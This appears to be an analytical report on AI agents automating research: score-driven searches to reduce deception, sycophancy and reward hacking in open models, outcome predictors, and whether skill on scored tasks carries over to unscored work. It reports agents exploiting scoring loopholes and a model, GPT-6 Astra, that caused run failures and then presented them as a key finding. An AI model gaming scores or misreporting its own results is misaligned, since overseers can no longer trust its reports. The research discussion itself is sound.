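*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) is strong evidence that agents can do the search once people have set up a good score. The agents' task was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a goal instead of doing what the user wants).

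For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed one of its own and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

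share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Going from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, so a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved gets zero.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

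For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

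This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas. The researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise anything, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say that it isn't a direct comparison and that taking the maximum biases the agents' figure upwards. Anthropic's summary reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and researchers closed 20%, but it apparently compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea.

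A better test of human judgment compared 30 new runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. An expert's starting idea seems to add little when agents have a good score to guide them and over a hundred attempts. But both groups began by reading the same survey of published research, so both had plenty of human ideas to work from.

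### What the people had already decided

Before any agent started, the team chose the ten failures and found several benchmarks for each. It inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers from every candidate benchmark by hand. It also picked models with room to improve, set the training budget, banned the use of answers from stronger models, and decided that a method would count only if it improved results on every benchmark.

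These choices affected the outcome. When agents optimised only one benchmark, their scores on it rose, but the improvement didn't generalise.

The team also had to decide how much harm to other abilities to accept, and it rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at exam questions, school mathematics or following instructions. But the instruction test had only 200 prompts, so it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods all passed, yet instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop is statistically clear, but if the methods had no effect, ten drops out of ten would happen only about once in 1,000 studies, or somewhat more often because some cases shared a starting model. The agents had no reason to avoid this damage, since drops within the limit carried no penalty.

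In a further experiment, models also did part of the benchmark design. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The score came from an audit in which one model invented test scenarios and another graded the replies, though the team still supplied the ten failures and a grading rubric for each. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 reached 65% with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

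### Predicting which idea will work

A good enough predictor of experimental results would save a team from running most of its experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions on pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. The predictor is given a description of each method, without results, and predicts which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Mule and colleagues later built a similar dataset from public leaderboards and trained much smaller models on it.

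| | Wen and colleagues | Mule and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pairs | Methods compared within one paper | Entries on the same leaderboard for a language task |
| Pairs for training | 6,000 | 10,619 |
| Pairs for testing | 1,585 | 869 |
| Accuracy after training | 77.0% (GPT-4.1 with a literature search) | 77.1% (Qwen3, 8 billion parameters) |
| Model without this training | About 52% (GPT-4.1) | 61.1% (GPT-5) |
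| Human experts | 48.9% on 45 pairs | Not tested |

Both teams showed the model every pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Flipping a coin each time would score 25%, while picking one idea at random and choosing it both times would score 50%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than guessing, but a model that scores 52% may have some real skill and answer inconsistently. Training may therefore have raised scores partly by making the answers more consistent.

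The human comparison used 45 pairs on language-model topics. Five researchers who knew the topic judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs. The trained system was right on 29, or 64.4%. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after seeing the results, raises the human score to 27. With so few pairs, the system's score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so its lead over the experts could be partly luck. It is clearer that the experts did poorly, at least with nine minutes per pair.

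A model might also score well by remembering results instead of predicting them. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in each test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and they limited the literature search to earlier papers. They also checked for shortcuts by adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which hardly changed the accuracy. They used a language model to generate hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas, and accuracy still averaged 68.5% on pairs where a shortcut would give the wrong answer.

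Their strictest check used unpublished ideas. In Si's earlier study, researchers had spent about 103 hours carrying out each idea, and 33 of these had a clear result against a baseline. The system was right on 21 of the 33, or 63.6%, which is encouraging but not far enough above half to rule out luck. If the figure is right, the system would make about 14 more correct choices per hundred than a coin flip. That would be well worth having, because each wrong choice wastes about a hundred hours of work.

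Mule and colleagues' test makes it easier for a model to succeed by learning which kinds of method tended to win on a leaderboard at the time. The training and test sets share no ideas, but they cover the same years and often the same leaderboards. On 705 pairs from other fields, with results from 2024 or later, the model that had scored 77.1% got 45.7%, slightly less than GPT-5's 46.0%. The best of their other trained versions got 49.1%. These pairs were harder for all the models, partly because they included near-ties, but the small model's large lead also almost disappeared.

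Some of the skill carries over to other data. One of the 8-billion-parameter models scored 67.5% on the pairs Wen and colleagues had collected, without training on them. So learned predictors are useful for comparing methods on a known benchmark, where past papers offer plenty of similar cases. There is less evidence that they work for an unusual idea in a new field.

### Trying everything instead of choosing

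Agents can also avoid choosing by running every experiment they can think of. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of the ideas on a long list work, and that an expert who thinks for $2,000 worth of time can pick one with a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one of n arbitrary ideas works is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

which reaches 30% at 18 ideas. The better option then depends on the cost of a run.

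| Cost of one run | 18 arbitrary runs | One run chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $900 | $2,050 |
| $5,000 | $90,000 | $7,000 |
| $5 million | $90 million | $5.002 million |

When a run costs less than about $118, paying an expert to choose ideas isn't worth the money. With $10,000 and runs at $50, a team could test 200 ideas and have a 98% chance of finding one that works. The same money would pay for about five expert choices, which would give the team an 83% chance.

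The team also has to recognise the ideas that work. If each useless idea looks good one time in twenty, 200 runs will produce about four real improvements and ten false ones. Repeating each of these 14 runs four times would cost $2,800 at $50 a run, but $280,000 at $5,000 a run. At $5 million a run, the 200 runs would cost $1 billion and the repeats another $280 million, so only the richest companies could use this approach.

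Real searches look much like the $50 case. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly changed a small model's training code and ran it for about five minutes each time. In two days it tried about 700 changes and kept around 20, or 3%. Together, the changes it kept cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by about 11%. Fortune (2026) reports that some critics considered this close to AutoML, an older kind of automated search over model designs and settings, although AutoML has no agent that reads papers and forms hypotheses.

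A simple search strategy can work as well as a complex one. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks. The simplest agent, which keeps a change only if it improves the validation score, did as well overall as one that explores a branching tree of options.

The company Prime Intellect has done this on a larger scale with the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as efficiently as possible. One version counts training steps and mostly limits changes to the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the model's numbers. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 runs by two agents over two weeks, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, the runs cost $42,000, or about $4 each. The best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. But the agents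 relied on new human entries to keep improving, and people intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

Good judgment still mattered, even when runs took this little compute. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect ran 18 models on the same contest without internet access. The models mostly found similar ideas, but Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record, while several others closed less than 10%. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 stayed ahead when every model had the same number of experiments, so their lead didn't come only from running more. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or treated their own crashes as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline results and retested rejected ideas after the recipe had changed.

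When runs take little compute, trying everything replaces judgment about which idea is good more than it replaces judgment about what a result means. The results also have to carry over to runs that take much more compute, and Prime Intellect isn't confident that methods from its speedrun would help train a large model.

### Rewards built from verdicts

Some judgments have no experimental outcome to predict, such as whether a question is worth asking. Researchers can still turn them into a score by copying the people who make them. A reward model is a program that learns from experts' choices to give each proposal a number r, usually so that

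chance that experts prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A program trained to predict experts' preferences gives each proposal a score. If proposal A scores one point higher than proposal B, the program predicts that experts will prefer A about 73% of the time. Unlike a panel of experts, it can grade as many proposals as reinforcement learning needs. A rubric instead splits the judgment into questions that a model can check one at a time, such as whether the plan includes a control group.

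Expert verdicts are expensive. At ten minutes per proposal, as in *TASTE*, experts would need 2,000 hours to compare 6,000 pairs of proposals, the number of pairs used to train Wen's predictor. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its researchers, that would cost $300,000. Citations cost almost nothing to collect, but they favour crowded topics and well-known laboratories.

A reward model trained on expert verdicts also learns the biases the experts share. If 30% of the verdicts are wrong at random, a model with enough data can still learn the right ranking, because the errors have no pattern. But if 30% are wrong because the experts all overrate a fashionable topic, the model learns to overrate it too, and an agent that optimises this reward will propose more and more work on that topic. Most pairs of experts in *TASTE* agreed no more often than chance, so on many proposals the experts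 may have no common verdict for the model to learn.

Teaching a model to sound like a careful reviewer isn't enough to improve its judgment of research ideas either. Mule and colleagues had GPT-5 write rubric-style comparisons of research ideas and kept only those that led to the right choice. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these comparisons left its accuracy at about 25%, the same as before. Further training on which idea had actually won raised it to 69%.

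Using verdicts to guide agents has also had mixed results. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the human ideas' scores of 36 and 41. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as those from the ordinary runs. In the separate audit, however, the new power-seeking method did much better than its ordinary counterpart, while the new sycophancy method did worse. Prime Intellect tried a similar rule in its May speedrun, and the agents couldn't beat even the starting recipe while the rule was in force.

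So agents can easily produce work that a novelty judge rates highly, but this doesn't reliably make the work better. The judge may also be wrong about what is novel. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that Claude Code repeatedly treated the cosine learning-rate schedule, a standard way to reduce the step size during training, as a creative breakthrough. A judge that made the same mistake would reward ordinary work.

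### Shallow and deep optimisation

Agents that can optimise a score well may still find only small adjustments. Manish Shetty examined this in a note for METR (2026), using the version of the nanoGPT speedrun that measures training time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Shetty sorted the records by how non-obvious their ideas were.

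| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Changing a setting or using a library | Installing a newer version of PyTorch, the standard training software |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases |
| Deep | A new idea, or a surprising use of one from another field | Adding information about pairs of neighbouring tokens to each layer |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon, a new optimizer |

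Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. Deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that speed-up by only about 1.5. A search that found only shallow and moderate improvements would have scored very well in this contest.

But the contest's score leaves out much of Muon's value, because it doesn't count how Muon was used outside the speedrun. Muon cut training time in the speedrun by 21%, less than the 30% from adopting a new library. Developers then used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

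Cunningham and Shetty turn the distinction into a model. Agents are like a robot picking apples that works fast but reaches only the lower branches:

apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find improvements. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the improvements and find those five times as fast as people for the same money. After half a unit of spending, agents working alone have found 55% of all improvements and people working alone have found 39%. After 0.9 units, each group has found 59%. After two units, people have found 86%, while agents have found 60%, the most they can reach.

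In this model, progress jumps with each new generation of agents, then plateaus unless the next generation arrives first. Running the same agent twice doesn't do the work of two people. But the model defines a low apple as whatever an agent can reach, so showing that agents will miss deep ideas would take separate evidence about what they find.

Four of the 77 speedrun records credit an AI system along with a person. Shetty rated all four shallow or moderate. None used an idea that originated in the contest, while about a third of the later records did. If agents used such ideas as often as human contributors, there would still be about a 20% chance of finding none in four records, so this is very weak evidence that agents are less original. One of the AI systems also found that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which everyone else had missed.

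Larger samples show a similar pattern. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 of the best solutions by research agents and found that most combined known techniques. When agents departed from standard techniques, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a new method that worked. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) found that agents switched from exploring to refining sooner than people had in the same machine learning competitions. Kirgis and colleagues set a minimum time for early exploration, but their agents still committed too soon, so telling agents to explore may not be enough.

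There are good reasons not to treat this limit as fixed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes game-playing systems that invented strategies by maximising reward alone, including a move in Go that surprised expert players and a plan in the board game Diplomacy to abandon the player's home territory. A score can therefore lead to ideas that experts haven't had. But those systems could play an enormous number of games, each with an exact result, while machine learning runs are slower and noisier.

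People rarely invent methods under these conditions either. Sherburn and Jaffe found no invented parts in either the experts' or the models' submissions. And many of the agents in these studies are already out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that whenever a new model comes out, researchers should retest every finding that agents can't do something.

On present evidence, scored search is very good at shallow improvements and can manage moderate ones. It might reach deep ideas in machine learning if runs took little enough compute, but these studies don't show it doing so.

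### What each route leaves over

When people set the score and agents optimise it, people still have to notice what needs a score. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent has nothing to work on if a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would allow far fewer attempts than a 30-minute training run. Benchmarks also stop being useful once models reach the top score, as happened immediately in another of Arcadia Impact's runs.

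Outcome predictors need two written ideas and a benchmark on which to compare them. Someone still has to come up with the ideas and decide that the benchmark is worth improving on. Published papers also include few of the worst failures, because these rarely get written up, and those are the projects a team would most want to be warned about.

Exhaustive search can't answer questions that require an expensive run. It may also miss ideas that agents don't find on any budget. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than people or to be unable to do it at all. If so, a team whose search has stalled would gain little by giving the same agents ten times the budget.

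Reward models still depend on human judgment where experts disagree or where nobody has given a verdict yet. A model trained on last year's proposals can rank similar ones this year. But if a surprising result makes half of those topics pointless, someone has to notice and collect new verdicts, because the model will keep ranking the old topics highly.

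## Whether skill learned on scored tasks carries over to unscored work

Models might pick up judgment as a by-product of training on checkable tasks. A model that has solved a million programming problems may have learned to plan, to notice when an approach is failing and to doubt its first answer. Those habits would also help it choose research problems and interpret odd results. If so, companies could improve models' judgment on unscored work by continuing to train them on scored tasks, and nobody would need to break judgment into parts.

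Skill learned on scored tasks may not carry over to unscored work, because training against a checker reinforces whatever passes the check. If the checker only runs tests on the code, a model gets no credit for making the code readable or for asking whether it is needed.

Skill can carry over in level, in rate of improvement, or in both. In a made-up example, suppose models can do scored tasks that take a person 8 hours but unscored tasks that take a person only 15 minutes, and both lengths double every four months. The rate has carried over completely, but the level has carried over badly, because the scored tasks are 32 times as long. Unscored skill is five doublings, or 20 months, behind scored skill, and would stay that far behind. The rate matters more than the level for forecasting when AI could take over research.

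Both are hard to measure because nobody has a good way to score the work. The rate is harder, because expert verdicts, like the benchmark scores that Lewis criticised, rank models without showing how far apart they are. Measuring scored and unscored work in human hours gives them a rough common unit, but Fithian found that equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty.

### Messier tasks and stricter judges

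Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, measured at 50% success, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They also checked whether the tasks used to measure it were unrealistically tidy, rating all but the shortest on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unverifiable answers, unclear scoring rules and irreversible mistakes. For each extra feature, agents did roughly 8% worse than task length would predict.

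But agents had been improving on the messier half of the tasks about as fast as on the tidier half. This is some of the best evidence that the rate of improvement carries over, but it is limited because none of the tasks was very messy. The highest rating was 8 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would be rated between 9 and 15. All the tasks were also scored automatically, which METR lists among the differences between its tasks and real ones. METR notes in that list, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, that automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments.

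A follow-up by METR in August 2025 judged the same work by both automated tests and human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real changes to open-source software, and its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. When METR's staff reviewed the code as a maintainer would, they found nothing fit to merge without changes. Even the code that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of a developer's time, about a third of what the whole job would have taken. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its current measurements, cites this result as part of the reason an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

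The drop from 38% to zero is large, but poor judgment doesn't explain all of it. Missing documentation, thin tests and bad formatting were common faults. A program can check for most of these, and once it does, avoiding them becomes scored work. The model is also very old now, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. The result is still a useful warning that a test suite can pass work that its owner would send back.

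### Faster progress where answers are easy to check

If skill carried over fully, faster progress in one kind of work should appear in others. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for speed-ups in four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, in which models write machine learning code. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and compared how well they predicted later results.

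The first three had clearly accelerated. Two straight lines fitted them best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML had not accelerated, and a single straight line fitted it best.

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. But Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which is also a programming test scored by machine. On WeirdML, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. If progress can fail to carry over between scored programming tests, it may depend mainly on what companies train for. Unscored work would then lag mainly because it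 is hard to train for. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on the work its staff do. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, and the models failed every task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) turned this into a regular evaluation with five categories of task, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to find the context and use the tools that an employee would. Graders mark the result against a rubric of what Epoch AI would expect from a person, and a score of 100% means it would be fine to automate the task.

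In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top of six models with 65% on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. GPT-6 Astra made this basic mistake in interpreting an anomaly even though it did better than the best human experts, on average, in *TasteVal*.

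*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the trial in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The direct predecessors of those two models did best in the October trial, so a benchmark seems to be a much better guide to which models will be best at this work than to whether their work is good enough.

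A pass-or-fail standard can hide a lot of progress. Suppose a task has ten rubric items, and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all ten in only about 1% of attempts. At 90% per item, that would rise to 35%, and at 95%, to about 60%. The model could therefore improve steadily for a year while still failing almost every task, then become able to do most tasks within a few months. Something like this has already happened once, with a simple chart-making task that Hong and colleagues dropped because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

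Hong and colleagues warn, however, that the 65% score may reflect success on the easier items. If the remaining 35% are mostly items that need judgment, the score could stay near 65% for a long time.

### METR's November update

METR's newest measurements cover both scored and unscored work. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

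Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they still trailed experts where feedback wasn't clear and fast. They did worse than people at one of these tasks, scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. No program can decide how good a philosophical argument is, so the right answers have to come from human judgment. As in *TASTE*, a model could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with experts who were wrong. The task is still a useful test of carry-over because companies have much less reason to train models on grading philosophy than on writing code, so any improvement is more likely to be a by-product of other training.

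The clearest trend is in designing evaluations. METR's assessment of the best models improved within a year, but its staff still found none of the designs useful. Sayash Kapoor, one of Kirgis's co-authors, said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

These results can't show whether models are improving at the same rate on both kinds of work. METR tested only a few judgment tasks, and Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, which also makes the 27-hour figure less certain.

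### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can partly avoid the artificial conditions of a test by recording how agents do on the work employees give them. OpenAI published such data on November 18, 2026. Its agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

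In September, OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher up to a few days. That is compatible with failing more than half of the tasks that take an afternoon, because a system can do some tasks of a given length and still fail most of them, and because much of what employees ask for isn't well defined.

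Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the company data with forecasts based on benchmarks, using the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete four times out of five. Faisal gives the underlying company figures as about 9 minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam converted each model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index into a METR horizon. The resulting horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure (roughly 9 hours) and 41 times Google's (roughly 6 hours). The scenario *AI 2027* predicted horizons more than 100 times as long as either company's.

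Naam argues that the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This claim matters more, because a widening gap would mean that the rate of improvement on scored tasks doesn't carry over to unscored work. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. At METR's doubling time, the horizon would grow only 2.2 to 2.6 times in four or five months, which is too little to explain all of the tripling. If OpenAI's horizon rose at all, Naam must be comparing it with a line steeper than METR's trend. Part of the tripling is therefore evidence against the forecasts rather than against carry-over.

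### How much of the gap is real?

Employees' tasks are not a random sample of research work, and some may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a result that was wrong, or to use data it has no permission to open. Naam lists this among the objections readers raised, and it matters a lot at 80% success.

Suppose an agent's chance of finishing a possible task is 1/(1 + t/4), where t is the task's length in hours. It finishes half of possible 4-hour tasks and 80% of possible 1-hour tasks. If 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible, whatever their length, it has to finish 94% of the possible ones to finish 80% overall. It can do that only on tasks of 15 minutes or less.

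| | All tasks possible | 15% of tasks impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 80% horizon | 1 hour | 15 minutes |

A modest share of impossible tasks cuts the 80% horizon by three quarters but the 50% horizon by only about 30%. The right-hand column looks much like OpenAI's data, with about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks done and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Other explanations would fit these two numbers equally well, including agents making careless mistakes on short tasks. A good employee given an impossible request would find that out and say so, so whether to leave such tasks out depends on whether noticing them is part of the skill.

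Familiarity with the work probably accounts for more of the gap. METR times people who are new to a task, such as contractors, and says this likely overestimates how long an expert would need. In the 2025 paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's maintainers to fix a few issues in METR's own code. OpenAI's hours are for researchers, who presumably know the project. If so, a job that METR counts as 5 hours might count as one hour or less by OpenAI's measure. Dividing Naam's 33 by 5 leaves a gap of less than sevenfold.

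The agent also lacks context, because it wasn't in the meetings where people explained what they wanted. This would lower its success on employees' tasks even if its judgment were excellent. Giving agents access to old messages and documents might partly fix this without any new skill.

The comparison is also uncertain. The 6-hour and 9-hour horizons come from Naam's conversion, not from direct measurement. When Naam instead used 26.7 hours, a reconstruction of the best benchmark horizon as of September 1, the ratios rose to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, widening the gap. Naam also had almost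 no data from Anthropic, whose agents may do better than those of OpenAI and Google.

At 50% success the gap is smaller. Agents that finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks have a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Correcting for context by the lower factor, 5, would shrink the gap to about two and a half times. The higher factor, 18, would give OpenAI's agents a longer horizon than the benchmark does, which can't be right because OpenAI reports worse results on employees' tasks.

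Models do perform at a lower level on messy work than on tidy work, but a factor of 33 to 41 probably overstates the gap. Naam's ratios are more useful as a warning to forecasters. Anyone who reads a METR horizon as the length of job an agent can reliably do in place of an employee will be wrong by a lot, whatever explains the ratios.

Much of the delegated work is also partly scored, in that an employee who asks for a bug fix or a plot usually knows what a good result would look like. Choosing the year's research problem is further from anything these companies measured.

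### A lag or a lasting gap

This evidence may mean that unscored skill follows the same curve as scored skill, only later. If horizons in both kinds of work double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months, and a 41-fold gap is 19 months. If so, Naam's numbers are much less reassuring to anyone who hopes that judgment will slow AI down, and correcting them for context would shorten the delay further.

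The other reading is that the gap will last, either because unscored skill reaches a ceiling or because it keeps growing too slowly to catch up. In an invented example that shows how the lag differs from slower growth, scored skill starts at 8 hours and doubles every 4 months, while unscored skill starts at 15 minutes.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored work | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
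| Unscored work if it doubles every 4 months | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 16 hours |
| Delay behind scored work | 20 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| Unscored work if it doubles every 12 months | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Delay behind scored work | 20 months | 28 months | 36 months |

Agents' current performance fits either reading, so only the trend can distinguish them. Several trends favour a lag. Agents improved on METR's messier tasks as fast as on its tidier ones. METR also found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, though the time horizons differed widely. Models got better at designing evaluations within a year. When Sherburn and Jaffe hid the metric in *TasteVal*, older and newer models lost similar shares of their efficiency, though that test was too small to be strong evidence.

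Two findings suggest a lasting gap, but neither is conclusive. OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly over four months, and strong models scored near chance in *TASTE*. Four months is a short time, and the mix of tasks may have changed. OpenAI reported in September that agents were taking on increasingly complex work, and people tend to hand over vaguer jobs once they trust an agent with clear ones. That would hold down the measured horizon even if the agents were improving quickly. In *TASTE*, the experts agreed so little that a real improvement could be hard to see.

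For messy work that eventually has a clear outcome, such as a delegated analysis that its owner can accept or reject, progress seems more likely than not to follow progress on scored tasks after a lag. For choosing problems, there is hardly any trend to extrapolate, and the few results so far are closer to flat.

Results from the next few generations of models should help. If the lag reading is right, OpenAI's 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about two hours in eleven months. If the horizon doubled only once a year, it would reach about half an hour in that time. Those outcomes are far enough apart to distinguish. A consistent error in the human times would mostly cancel out. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, even though the horizons themselves changed a lot. But the tasks would have to stay comparable, which could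 be done, for example, by giving each new model the same sealed set of old requests.

If unscored work is only lagging behind, several kinds of it should also improve at about the same time. Epoch AI's rubric scores would climb, most of all on the items that need judgment. METR's staff would start using some of the evaluations that models design, and models in *TASTE* would agree with experts more often on the pairs where experts agree with one another. If the gap is lasting, new models would set benchmark records while these results hardly changed.

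Some improvements would be misleading evidence of carry-over. If a company trained a model on thousands of expert verdicts about research proposals, the model might get much better at judging proposals. That would be progress towards automating research, but it wouldn't be carry-over, because the company would have built a score for the work first. If skill at each kind of unscored work jumps only after someone has built a score for it, the lasting-gap reading is right about carry-over, and progress will depend on how quickly people can build the next score. Improvement at something no company had trained models to do would be much stronger evidence of carry-over.
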